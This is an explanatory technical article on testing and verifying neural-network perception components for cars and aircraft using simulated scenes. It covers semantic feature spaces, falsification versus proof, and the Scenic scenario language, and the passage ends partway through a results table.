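# Testing and Verifying Perception Systems with Simulated Scenes: Semantic Feature Spaces and Scenario Languages

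## Perception components and why they are tested on simulated scenes

A self-driving car's perception component turns camera images into usable facts, such as where the nearest vehicle is. Today it is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values that engineers set by running it on labelled examples and correcting its errors. Nobody writes down its rules, so reading the code reveals little about when it will fail, and engineers have to test it by running it. Many do so on simulated scenes. They describe a scene by a few quantities that a person can interpret, such as the positions of the cars, the time of day and the amount of rain. A simulator turns that description into an image, and the engineers compare the component's output with the description. Engineers also test perception components for aircraft and robots this way.

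The approach takes much of its vocabulary from formal methods, the field of computer science in which researchers state a system's requirements mathematically and then try to prove that the system meets them. It also shares that field's aim of making exact claims about a whole range of conditions, whereas ordinary testing gives a score on a set of images.

### What goes in and what comes out

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) defines a perception component as a map from raw input, such as pixels, to a prediction or an estimate of some state of the world.

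One perception component is squeezeDet, a neural network that finds objects in road images in real time. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) used it as a car detector in *Scenic*. It takes a colour image of 1248 by 384 pixels and returns a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a category ("car") and a confidence score.

The other is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) examined it in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. A forward-facing camera sits on the right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the plane's cross-track error, which is its distance to the left or right of the centreline, and its heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the centreline. The network has 24 layers, according to *Assumption Generation for the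 Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). A handwritten controller turns the estimates into a steering angle.

Scoring TaxiNet's network takes only subtraction. If the plane stands 2.0 m left of the line and the network returns 1.4 m, the error is 0.6 m. Scoring a detector means counting. Suppose a set of test images contains 50 cars, and the detector draws 60 boxes, of which 45 match a car. Those 45 are true positives (tp). The other 15 boxes are false positives (fp), and the 5 cars without a box are false negatives (fn). Then

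- precision = tp / (tp + fp) = 45 / 60 = 75%, the share of boxes that are right;
- recall = tp / (tp + fn) = 45 / 50 = 90%, the share of cars found.

Describing a detector requires both precision and recall, because either is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A detector that boxes only the most obvious car in the set has perfect precision and very low recall. The opposite happened in the *Scenic* experiments, where the network reported one car, seen from behind at a slight angle, as three. Recall on that image was 100% and precision was 33.3%.

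Even together, the two numbers don't measure how dangerous an error is. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, note that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 m dead ahead. They estimated how hard a vehicle would have to brake or swerve because of each error that several detection and tracking systems made on two large sets of recorded drives. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for being critical. They chose the thresholds themselves and present the measure as a way of sorting errors, not as a replacement for tests of the whole vehicle.

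### What a simulator supplies

CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) is an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal video game engine. The engine draws the streets and computes the physics. The program under test runs separately, sending steering, throttle and brake commands and receiving sensor readings. Other commands change the weather, the light, and the number of cars and pedestrians. The first version had two towns with a total of 4.3 km of road, and 18 combinations of light and weather. Flight simulators do the same job for aircraft. For TaxiNet, X-Plane drew the view from the wing and computed how the plane moved.

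Collecting real images and labelling them by hand is slow and expensive, and some events, such as a crash or a child running into the road, are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to stage. Simulators avoid these problems, but their most useful property for testing perception is that they place every object themselves, so the correct answer (the ground truth) is available without hand labelling. CARLA gives the exact location and bounding box of each moving object, and images that record the true depth or category of every pixel. The newer *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) even extracts the fraction of an object that other objects hide, which a human labeller could only guess from a photograph.

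### Testing the component alone or in closed loop

The simplest test, called an open-loop or offline test, evaluates the component on its own. Engineers choose a set of images in advance, run the network on each, and score the outputs. The outputs do not affect later images.

In a closed-loop test, the perception component's output steers the machine. If TaxiNet's network estimates that the plane is a metre farther left than it is, the controller steers right, and the camera then records the runway from a position the plane would not otherwise have reached. The next estimate depends on that image, and this cycle repeats throughout the run, which lasted 30 seconds in the Boeing study.

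Closed-loop driving can make errors matter less or more. A false detection that lasts a single frame may vanish before the brakes respond, but small errors can accumulate until the vehicle is in situations absent from its training data. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared open-loop and closed-loop tests in simulation and found that offline error predicted closed-loop driving even less well than earlier studies had reported. A survey of driving networks, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), attributes part of the disagreement to the fact that open-loop tests score the system in situations an expert driver got into, while closed-loop tests score it in situations it got into itself.

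A crash in a closed-loop run does not show which part of the system caused it, but ground truth from the simulator can help identify the cause. In the Boeing study, Fremont and colleagues took the runs in which the plane had strayed too far and repeated them, giving the controller the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network's errors, not the controller, accounted for all the failures.

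### Why "contains a car" has no formula

To verify a program, one normally proves that if its input meets one condition, its output will meet another. This works for some neural networks, such as a network version of ACAS-Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020) cite in *CAMUS*. The network's inputs are quantities such as the position of an intruding aircraft, so a requirement can be written as inequalities between numbers with a known physical meaning. Researchers have proved several such requirements.

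With a camera, the input condition would have to be "this grid of colour values shows a car". Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, calculate that there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Hardly any of these are pictures of anything, and nobody has a formula that picks out the ones that show a car, whether from behind, at dusk, or half hidden by a van. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also point out that a formula that could tell without mistakes whether an image contains pedestrians, and where, would already do the network's job, making the network unnecessary.

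People can specify how a perception component should behave near a single image. For an image x that a person has labelled, the component must give the same output for every image x + δ in which the change δ is smaller than some bound ε. This condition is called local robustness, and much research on neural networks studies it. It covers only near-copies of x, though. If x shows a car, a photograph of the same car taken an hour later in the rain differs from x in almost every pixel and lies far outside the bound.

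The way round the difficulty is to start from the scene. Going from an image to a description of its contents is the hard problem that the network is supposed to solve; going from a description to an image is ordinary computer graphics. So let θ be a description of a scene, and let Θ be the set of all descriptions under consideration, its semantic feature space. A renderer R turns θ into an image R(θ), and the perception component f turns that image into an output f(R(θ)). The requirement Φ can now compare the output with θ itself:

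for every θ in Θ, Φ(θ, f(R(θ))) holds.

For TaxiNet, θ might place the plane 2 m left of the centreline at 4 pm under a clear sky, and Φ might require an estimate within half a metre of the truth. Neither sets a condition on pixels. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) uses the same chain from scene to image to output, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues base their formal requirement on it. The drawback is that "pedestrian" then means whatever the simulator draws as one.

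*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) suggests a second, complementary answer: engineers often don't need an exact requirement for the perception component, because they can state one for the whole system. For example, an emergency braking system might be required to keep the car more than 5 m from any obstacle ahead. A closed-loop simulation can check this requirement directly because it involves distances rather than images.

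### Searching for a failure and proving there is none

There are two ways to check a requirement that covers a set of scenes. One is falsification, the search for a scene that violates the requirement, called a counterexample. A single counterexample shows that the requirement does not hold. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, for instance, found a scene in which a network missed some traffic cones because the car behind them was orange, and the simulated vehicle crashed. A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the requirement holds. The Boeing study ran TaxiNet more than 4,000 times from random starting conditions, with the time of day anywhere between 6 am and 6 pm. Many of those runs failed, but even if all of them had succeeded, infinitely many times of day would have remained untested.

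Verification is a proof that the requirement holds for every scene in a stated set, sampled or not. It is much harder to get. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia say that one cannot expect a proof for the closed-loop systems they study, which have complicated dynamics and parts whose workings nobody can inspect. Girard-Satabin and colleagues did obtain one, for a toy version of a car's perception unit. Some papers use the word more loosely. In the Berkeley papers, "simulation-based verification" includes searches that can only find failures, so a paper with "verification" in its title may not contain a proof.

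### From a white paper to whole driving systems

Much of this work comes from Sanjit Seshia's group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in July 2016, set out the programme of modelling the system and its environment, stating a property, and returning either a proof or a counterexample. In a 2017 paper, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia put a neural network inside a simulated braking system and, by their account, made the first attempt to falsify closed-loop requirements for a system of this kind. They first analysed the car with an imaginary classifier that was always right and another that was always wrong, to find the region where the classifier's answer could decide the outcome. They then searched that region for misclassifications. Scenic, a language for describing sets of scenes, and VerifAI, a toolkit that searches them,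 followed in 2019, and the TaxiNet study in 2020. Also in 2020, the group repeated simulated tests of a driverless Lincoln on a real track, as Seshia recounts in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2021).

Researchers now often test complete driving systems. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) scores driving agents against 19 prioritized objectives, so that avoiding a collision can outrank staying in lane. *VAST* (2026) connects Scenic to the AWSIM simulator and the Autoware driving software. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses language models to turn crash reports into Scenic programs, which then test Autoware in CARLA. Some newer systems are end-to-end, meaning that one network turns sensor data directly into a trajectory or a control command (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*,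 2025). Because such a system has no separate estimate of where the cars are, testers can only apply requirements to the driving itself. Researchers also still test single components. Ma and colleagues trained a program to move a virtual camera around an object until Segment Anything, a widely used network for outlining objects in images, got the outline wrong. The program found failures on common objects in plain surroundings.

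### Four premises

All of these results concern simulated scenes. They show that the real system is safe only if four further things are true.

1. The requirement states what is wanted. Boeing asked that TaxiNet keep the plane within 1.5 m of the centreline. A plane that weaves from side to side inside that band passes, and no simulation can settle whether that is acceptable.
2. The search or proof covered the set of scenes. Thousands of random runs can miss a narrow band of bad conditions.
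3. The chosen parameters include the variation that matters. The TaxiNet study varied six: the plane's position (two numbers), its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The researchers had also tried a tyre mark on the runway and dropped it when it made no noticeable difference. A dirty lens was not on the list.
4. The component treats rendered data as it would treat real data. X-Plane seemed to draw no rain at all until the rain setting reached about 25%, so a scene with light rain in its description could come out dry in the image.

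Showing that a system has a fault requires fewer assumptions than showing that it meets its requirement. One counterexample is enough, even if the remaining scenes are untested, provided that the requirement is correct and the rendered image affects the network as a photograph would. A proof improves on a search only in coverage. Even a correct proof over every scene the simulator can render does not show that the network would respond the same way to a real runway in drizzle.

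## Semantic feature spaces: describing an input by its scene

To understand the statement "the component works on every scene in Θ", a reader has to know what a scene description contains, how it becomes an image, and whether an image can be traced back to a single description.

### From a description to an output

X is the set of all possible images of the camera's size, and Y is the set of all possible outputs. The renderer R maps Θ to X, and the perception component f maps X to Y, so the function under test is f(R(θ)). For TaxiNet, this function takes the six scene settings, renders an image as an intermediate step, and returns two numbers, the estimated offset and heading.

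Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) use the same chain in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*. Their θ can include the pose, colour and texture of objects, as well as camera pose, lighting, weather and background. In the VerifAI paper, Dreossi and colleagues call Θ the abstract feature space, in contrast to the concrete feature space of pixels, and also allow it to include settings of the controller or the network.

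An entry can be a number, such as distance, a choice from a list, such as cloud type, or an angle, such as compass direction. Angles wrap around, so 359° and 1° are neighbours although the numbers are far apart. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) render 2,618 three-dimensional object models under nine parameters: four for the camera (azimuth, elevation, distance and roll), three for the light and two for the background colour. Before analysing the results, they replaced each angle by its sine and cosine, which puts 359° next to 1°. Some combinations of values are impossible, such as two cars in the same spot. Jain and colleagues assume a correction step that, for example, keeps a moved car on the road. In practice, Θ is therefore often a box of values with the impossible combinations removed.

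With so few parameters, people can look at how a network's answer depends on the scene. Galella and colleagues rendered each object under 5,000 combinations of the nine values and showed the images to 20 image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. For all 20, camera distance and elevation were among the three parameters that best predicted failure. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, plotted a classifier's confidence against the direction from which the camera views a teapot. A small change in direction cut the confidence of Inception-v3, a well-known classifier, from 100% to almost 0%, while people in their laboratory recognised the teapot from every side. They also found patches of failure, which they call traps, in the middle of regions where the network is otherwise very confident.

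Even a few parameters can define a large space. Hamdi and Ghanem point out that mapping n parameters fully, at N values each, takes N^n images. With 100 values each, two parameters take 10,000 images and nine take a billion billion.

### The desert road

In their 2017 work on emergency braking, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia described the same idea in terms of abstraction, the standard technique in formal methods of replacing a complicated object with a simpler one for analysis. They take a subset X̃ of relevant images from the image set X and define an abstract set A. An abstraction function α maps each image in X̃ to a point of A, and a concretisation function γ maps each point of A to an image in X̃. In the later notation, A is Θ and γ is R.

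In the paper's worked example, X is the set of all 256 to the power 1,800,000 colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, each made up of 1.8 million colour values. The images in X̃ all show one car on a two-lane highway in a desert, and only three things vary: the car's position across the road, its distance from the camera, and the brightness. Each is scaled to run from 0 to 1, so A is the cube [0,1]³. The point (0,0,0) is a dark picture with the car on the left and close to the camera, and (1,0,0) is the same picture with the car on the right. At (1,1,1) the car is on the right and far away, and the picture is bright.

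The cube is continuous and X is finite, though very large, so the cube has more points than X has images. The cube is still manageable because each point has three coordinates instead of 1.8 million, and a person can interpret them.

The researchers spread 1,000 points through the cube, generated a picture for each, and ran two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, to see whether they found a car. They then interpolated between the points to get a simplified map from the cube to the answers "car" and "no car". AlexNet tended to find the car when it was in one of the two lanes and to miss it in the middle of the road, and the researchers suggest that its training set may have had too few pictures of cars there. Inception-v3 did better, but it missed the car at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), a point surrounded by correct answers, where the car is to the left, at medium brightness and almost as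 close as the cube allows. The maps are approximate, and on 300 further random points they disagreed with the network 26 times for AlexNet and 52 times for Inception-v3.

The distance axis also connects the pictures to the physics of the car, because the cases where the classifier's answer can decide the outcome form a slice of the cube. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) shows two pictures from this example in which Inception-v3 missed the car. In one, the car is too far away to be a hazard. In the other, it is slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough that missing it could violate the safe-distance requirement.

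This procedure needs only γ, since the program picks a point, generates its picture and runs the network. The function α matters for interpretation, because it would let someone start from a picture and find the point of the cube it belongs to.

### Robustness and counterexamples among scenes

A requirement can compare the output with the truth recorded in θ, as the TaxiNet requirement on the estimated offset does. It can also compare the outputs for two similar scenes. Jain and colleagues call this second property semantic robustness. For a given scene θ:

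for every θ′ in Θ, if θ′ is close to θ, then f(R(θ′)) is close to f(R(θ)).

The application determines what "close" means for outputs. A classifier should give the same label, while TaxiNet's estimate should change slightly when the plane moves slightly. A semantic counterexample, in their sense, is a scene near θ that breaks this condition. In one of their pictures, small changes to the position, orientation and colour of the cars made a detector miss a grey car in the foreground.

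This sense of "counterexample" is narrower than the usual one, which does not require a counterexample to lie near any other scene. The difference matters because a detector can be robust without being correct. For example, a detector that misses a car in θ and in every nearby scene is robust there. We can infer something about correctness from semantic robustness only when we already know that the answer at θ is right.

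Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, fit pixel changes and scene changes into one scheme with three conditions. The altered input must belong to a set of allowed inputs, its distance from the original must satisfy a stated bound, and the network's behaviour must change by a stated amount. For pixel changes, the distance is the size of the difference between two images, while for scenes a function μ measures how similar two descriptions are. The third condition also differs for scenes, which count as counterexamples only if they make the whole system, such as the braking car, violate its requirement. The paper also uses μ to keep a set of counterexamples varied, so that it does not consist of one failure found many times.

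Tests need to vary scene parameters together, because changing them one at a time can miss failures. When Jain and colleagues changed one kind of parameter at a time in road scenes, the performance of the car detector squeezeDet barely changed. Its mean average precision, a score that combines precision and recall over many confidence thresholds, was 99.4 on unaltered scenes and stayed between 98.2 and 99.7. Changing the cars' position and rotation at the same time lowered it to 82, and changing their shape as well lowered it to 65.9. They found these scenes by following gradients through the renderer.

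### Pixel changes, latent codes and image edits

Three other ways of varying an input are easy to confuse with a semantic feature space, partly because researchers call some of them "semantic".

Local robustness covers only a pixel ball, the images within a small distance ε of a labelled one. In the desert example, this ball extends a tiny way in all 1.8 million directions, while the images that γ produces form something like a three-dimensional sheet that runs a long way through the same space. Shifting the car by one lane moves the image out of the ball, and adding faint random noise moves it off the sheet, so a guarantee about one set does not extend to the other. Fremont and colleagues prefer to look for semantic failures because they could easily arise in the real world. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia also give priority to semantic changes, but say that arbitrary pixel changes remain worth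 studying for security, since an attacker may choose the pixels.

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, tested whether networks that resist small pixel changes also resist changes in color. They took small photographs from ten classes and shifted the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another, leaving the brightness unchanged. For each photograph they tried up to 1,000 random shifts until the network made a mistake. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of a network that other researchers had trained to withstand small pixel changes fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so that training gave almost no protection against the color shifts. Accuracy fell this far partly because each image got up to 1,000 attempts; a single random hue shift caused a mistake on a little over 14% of the images.

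A space with hue and saturation as its two coordinates does not describe a scene. A hue shift that turns a red car green also moves the sky and the grass round the colour wheel by the same angle, whereas repainting the car would leave them unchanged. The desert cube's brightness axis has the same limitation. It measures the brightness of the finished picture, so (1,1,1) does not specify a position of the sun.

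A generative model's latent codes provide another set of coordinates. The model is a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image, and its latent codes are these numbers and the values that its inner layers compute from them. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) made test images by generating a picture of a given class while slightly changing the values in the model's first six layers, which tend to control high-level properties such as the shape and position of objects. Nobody has to write a list of parameters, and the model has learned from photographs how images vary. However, the coordinates have no names, so there is no record of what the altered image shows. Dunn and colleagues assume that its class has stayed the same. In their earlier experiments, people agreed for around 80% of the images. The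 researchers consider this enough for finding faults, but a network that changed its answer on one of the remaining images may have been right.

When an image is generated from a scene description, the description supplies its label. Jain and colleagues showed 30 people objects from their semantic counterexamples, and the participants named them correctly 98% of the time. The two experiments used different images and questions, so the gap between 80% and 98% is only a rough guide, but it is in the expected direction.

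*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) combines named features with a generative model. An expert writes a tree of features, such as the vehicle in front, its colour, and the options black, green and blue. An image-editing model then receives a written instruction to change only one feature in an existing picture. One test required that the car not accelerate when another vehicle was within 10 m ahead in the same lane, and pictures with a blue, green or teal vehicle consistently produced failures. Teal was not in the expert's tree, but a second model that compares pictures added it through one of the tree's open slots. Mozumder and colleagues argue that simulators limit testers to scenes that the simulator can draw and its parameters can express. Their method avoids that limit but gives up a fixed Θ, so testers cannot claim to have covered every scene while the space is still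 growing. An instruction such as "make the vehicle blue" also leaves the model to choose the shade.

### Is the abstraction well defined?

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia require α to be injective, so no two images share a point of A. If the renderer also gave every point its own image, images and descriptions would correspond one to one, and each could be recovered from the other. Real renderers break this correspondence in several ways, some more harmful than others.

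Suppose one scene has a van 10 m ahead, and a second scene adds a car completely hidden behind the van. The two descriptions differ but the images are identical, so no function can recover the scene from the image, even though each scene has exactly one image. Rain in X-Plane seems to behave the same way, because settings of 5% and 20% both come out dry. If the requirement is that the detector must box every car, any output for the van image is wrong for one of the two scenes, and the resulting counterexample comes from a badly written requirement. The usual remedy is to require detection only of objects that are sufficiently visible, which a simulator can check. The 2019 formalisation has the same problem when it measures how varied a set of failing images is, because it applies the inverse of R to each image, and that inverse does not exist where two scenes share an image. But a program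 that generated the images already has their descriptions, and Dreossi and colleagues compare these directly in their own summary of the method.

Conversely, one description can give many images. A simulator may scatter roadside bushes at random or add grain to imitate a real sensor. R(θ) is then no longer a single image, and the network may find the car in one rendering and miss it in the next. This damages the definition more than the hidden car does, because "f is correct at θ" is no longer simply true or false. Engineers can restore the definition by adding an input ω, the random seed from which the simulator generates its random choices, so that R(θ, ω) is a single image. But seeds 17 and 18 produce unrelated choices, so "a small change" in ω has no meaning. A claim about θ must then either hold for every seed or become a statement about probability. The picture editor in SeFaR is random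 in this way. Mozumder and colleagues make ten edits for each picture and feature and keep the pictures that fail, since the feature's name alone would not reproduce them.

The lack of an agreed scale for scene parameters doesn't affect f(R(θ)), but it weakens any result that depends on the distance between scenes. "Bad weather" can be replaced with numbers for rain, fog and the height of the sun, but this doesn't settle whether 10% more rain is a larger change than moving a car by half a metre. Jain and colleagues say it is unclear whether any single function can measure distance across such a mixed space, and that adding a small change to a value is simple for a position but less so for weather or background. They chose a separate step size for each parameter, 0.25 for weather and 0.01 for position, after three people had inspected the pictures, so their changes are "small" in the judgement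 of those three viewers. A scene on which the detector misses a car is a failure on any scale, but whether it is the nearest failure, or whether a network is robust within a given distance, depends on the scale.

The range chosen for each parameter has a similar effect. Galella and colleagues sampled camera distance between 1 and 8 units and standardised each parameter over its sampled range. If they had stopped at 4 units, distance would probably have looked less important. They describe their data set as a way to compare models under common conditions and say that it does not measure robustness in deployment.

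Finally, some images have no description. For a real photograph of a road, there is almost certainly no θ whose rendering matches it pixel for pixel, because the parameters do not include the cracks in the asphalt, the dust or the lens. Jain and colleagues found a large mismatch even without photographs. They took images of road scenes from a virtual world and ran them, unchanged, through a program that estimates a description from an image and then renders the image again. The returned images contained so many artefacts that they retrained the detector on 6,339 of them before testing, so the network they tested was not the one they had started with.

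For such a photograph α is undefined, and even a proof about every θ in Θ does not cover it. Jain and colleagues also allow R to stand for a camera. A real scene then has a description once someone measures where the cars are and how hard it is raining. But the camera is a different function from the renderer, and it gives many images for the same θ, because everything that Θ leaves out still affects the picture.

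## Scenario languages: programs that define sets of scenes

A list of parameter ranges is easy to write, but it allows unrealistic and impossible scenes. Fremont and colleagues point out in the 2019 Scenic paper that if twelve cars are given uniformly random positions and headings, some face sideways or backwards. Engineers also want particular kinds of scene, such as a car parked at the kerb or a traffic jam, and they need to know how often each variant comes up to interpret a failure rate.

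Scenic lets them write all this as a short program that places objects in the scene, partly at random. Each run produces one scene. Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, meaning that it mixes ordinary instructions with random choices and conditions. People use most such languages to infer the likely causes of data, whereas Scenic generates new scenes.

### A program built up line by line

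After a line that loads a library for the simulator, the smallest driving program is

```
ego = Car
Car
```

The first line creates a car and names it `ego`. The camera sits on this car, so every program must define it. The second line creates another car. Neither line gives a position or direction, so both cars use the defaults from the library's definition of `Car`, which are a uniformly random point on the road and the direction of traffic at that point. The library contains the map and the object types. The language itself contains only general geometry, so Fremont and colleagues could also use it to scatter rocks and pipes in front of a simulated Mars rover.

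The next version places the second car relative to the first:

```
ego = Car
carB = Car offset by (Range(-8, 8), Range(15, 35))
```

`Range(15, 35)` is a uniformly random number between 15 and 35. The pair gives the distance in metres to the side and ahead, relative to the ego car. It overrides the default position of `carB` but not its default heading, so the car still points along the road wherever it is placed.

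Real cars do not line up perfectly with the road. Adding `facing Range(-5, 5) deg` would not fix this, because Scenic measures a plain angle from north, and every car would then point within 5° of north whichever way the road ran. The programmer has to attach the angle to the road:

```
carB = Car offset by (Range(-8, 8), Range(15, 35)),
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
```

Here `roadDirection` is a vector field, a function that gives a direction at every point of the map.

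Scenic enforces three conditions by default. Every object must lie inside the workspace (in the driving library, the road), no two objects may overlap, and the ego car must be able to see each of them. The programmer can add others with `require`. For an oncoming car:

```
ego = Car
carB = Car offset by (Range(-8, 8), Range(15, 35)),
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection,
    with viewAngle 30 deg
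require carB can see ego
```

The last line holds only if the ego car lies in a cone 30° wide in front of `carB`. Since `carB` also points along its own lane, it must be in a lane of oncoming traffic, although the program never mentions lanes. In this version of Scenic, "can see" depends only on distance and angle, so a car completely hidden behind a van still counts as visible.

A `require` statement restricts the set of scenes that a program defines. Despite its name, it does not specify what the perception component must do with those scenes, and neither does the rest of the program.

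The statement `require[0.5] carB can see ego` sets a soft condition, meant to hold in at least half of the scenes. `mutate carB` adds normally distributed noise to the car's position and heading, with default standard deviations of 1 m and 5°. Mutation is useful when an engineer has one exact scene, such as a reconstruction of a real event, and wants many slight variations of it.

### The distribution that a program defines

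Formally, a Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. The interpreter runs the program from top to bottom, draws a value at each random expression, adds any mutation noise and then checks the conditions. If a hard condition fails, it discards the run. The probabilities of the surviving runs no longer add up to 1, so they have to be scaled up until they do. If P is the distribution without the conditions and C is the set of scenes that satisfy them all, the program defines

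P(θ | C) = P(θ) / P(C) for θ in C, and 0 for every other scene.

For example, `x = Range(0, 1)` followed by `require x > 0.5` makes x uniform between 0.5 and 1.

The condition in this example affects only the variable that appears in it, but a condition can shift other variables too. Suppose that 80% of a map's road surface is narrow streets and 20% is wide avenues, and that a randomly placed pair of cars satisfies the conditions 10% of the time on a street and 40% of the time on an avenue. Then 8% of all runs produce a street scene and 8% produce an avenue scene, so half of the finished scenes show avenues, although the program places the ego car uniformly over the road. Someone who reads the program and expects 80% of the scenes to show streets will misjudge what the test measured.

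Fremont and colleagues define the soft condition `require[p]` as a hard condition that the interpreter enforces with probability p and otherwise ignores. They conclude that the condition holds in at least a share p of the scenes, but whether it does depends on when the interpreter makes its random choice. For example, p might be 0.5 and the condition might hold in 20% of unrestricted runs. If the interpreter chooses once per scene and then retries until a run succeeds, the condition holds in 60% of scenes, because it holds in all of the half where it is enforced and by chance in a fifth of the other half. If the interpreter chooses again at every attempt, as the paper's formal rules imply, the condition holds in only 33% of scenes, below the claimed 50%. Of 100 attempts, the interpreter enforces the condition in 50 and accepts 10 of these. It accepts all of the other 50, and 10 of them satisfy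 the condition by chance, so the condition holds in 20 of the 60 accepted scenes.

Unlike ordinary programming languages, the language does not allow an `if` to depend on a random value, except in descriptions of moving agents. A program therefore cannot randomly choose whether to include a third car, so Fremont and colleagues wrote four programs to cover scenes of one to four cars. The restriction also gives each program a fixed list of random quantities, known before it runs, which makes faster sampling possible.

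### How Scenic orders the specifiers

Phrases such as `offset by ...` and `facing ...` are called specifiers. A programmer can list them in any order, which is convenient but leaves Scenic to work out which to evaluate first. In

```
Car left of spot by 0.5, with model BUS
```

the phrase `left of` puts the vehicle's right-hand edge half a metre from the spot. The position of its centre therefore depends on its width, and the width depends on the model. Scenic has to settle the model first, then the width, then the position.

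It treats each specifier as a function that takes some properties (its dependencies) and returns others, and builds the object in these steps:

1. It finds one specifier for each property. An explicit specifier takes precedence over an optional one, and both take precedence over the class default. For instance, `on road` fixes the position and offers the road's direction as an optional heading, which `facing 20 deg` overrides. Two explicit specifiers for the same property cause an error.
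2. It draws a graph with an arrow from each specifier to those that need its result.
3. If the arrows form a loop, it reports an error.
4. Otherwise it evaluates the specifiers in an order that respects every arrow.

`Car left of 0 @ 0, facing roadDirection` creates a circular dependency (`0 @ 0` is the 2019 notation for the point at the origin). Scenic needs the car's heading to determine which side is left, and the car's position to look up the road's direction. Replacing the bare point with a spot on the kerb, which has its own direction, removes the circular dependency.

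### Drawing scenes from a program

The simplest way to sample the distribution is rejection sampling, which runs the program repeatedly until a scene meets its conditions C. This gives exactly the right distribution, but takes 1/P(C) runs per scene on average. If the conditions hold in one run in a million, each scene takes a million runs on average, and if they contradict each other, the sampler never stops.

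Before it samples anything, Scenic reduces the waste by removing positions that could never lead to a valid scene. Fremont and colleagues describe three kinds of this pruning.

Containment pruning uses the rule that an object must lie wholly inside a region. If a car 2 m wide must lie wholly on the road, its centre must be at least 1 m from the kerb. Scenic shrinks the road by that margin and samples the centre from what remains.

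Orientation pruning applies when the program limits both the angle and the distance between two objects. For example, a program might require the second car to face the first and be within 50 m of it. The driving library divides the road into polygons, each with one traffic direction. In each polygon, Scenic keeps only the part within 50 m of a polygon with roughly opposite traffic, so it discards the middle of a large one-way system.

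Size pruning applies to wide arrangements, such as three lanes of queueing cars. If a polygon is too narrow to hold the whole arrangement, at least one car must be in another polygon. Scenic therefore keeps only the part of the narrow polygon that is close enough to another polygon.

All three pruning methods are sound, so they never remove a position that could lead to a valid scene. Positions are equally likely before pruning, and the remaining ones are equally likely afterward, so the final distribution does not change. Fremont and colleagues report that pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of 3 or more, and that every scenario they tried and considered "reasonable" took at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds. A program whose conditions hold once in a million runs would still be too slow to sample with a threefold reduction.

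### Two experiments with a car detector

Fremont and colleagues tested the car detector squeezeDet on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The game does not supply a map of its roads, so they reconstructed one from an overhead picture. Because the map was imperfect, some cars ended up on pavements or central reservations. They removed those images by hand, so the final image sets follow the programs only approximately.

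In the first experiment, the researchers tested the detector under different conditions. Four general programs produced scenes of one to four cars, each within 10° of the road's direction, with random weather and time of day. The researchers trained the network on 4,000 of these images and tested it on 200 new ones. They then fixed the time and weather in the programs to make two more test sets, one at noon in sunshine and one at midnight in rain. Precision was 83.1% on the general scenes, 85.7% in good conditions and 72.8% in bad ones. Recall was 92.6%, 94.3% and 92.8%. On rainy nights, the network found about as many of the cars as usual but drew many more wrong boxes. The researchers suggest that it had seen too few rainy nights, since rain was the less likely weather in their training programs, but they did not test this explanation by retraining. They also give no spread for these figures,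 so the 2.6-point difference in precision between general and good conditions could be chance, though the drop of about 10 points on rainy nights is less likely to be.

The second experiment was about training. It used a six-line program to describe a hard case for a detector, one car partly hidden behind another. The program puts a car somewhere in view and a second one 4 to 10 m farther along the line of sight, shifted 1.25 to 2.75 m to the left or right so that part of it shows. Each car also deviates from the road's direction by a random angle, which the program draws separately with `resample`. Without `resample`, all the cars would deviate by the same angle.

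The baseline was 5,000 images from Driving in the Matrix, a set of screenshots that other researchers had collected while the game's software drove. Fremont and colleagues replaced 250 of them, or 5%, with images of overlapping cars and retrained the network. They did this eight times with different random selections. The table below gives precision, recall, and average precision, which combines the two.

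| Training images | Tested on | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Matrix | Matrix scenes | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 36.1 ± 1.1 |
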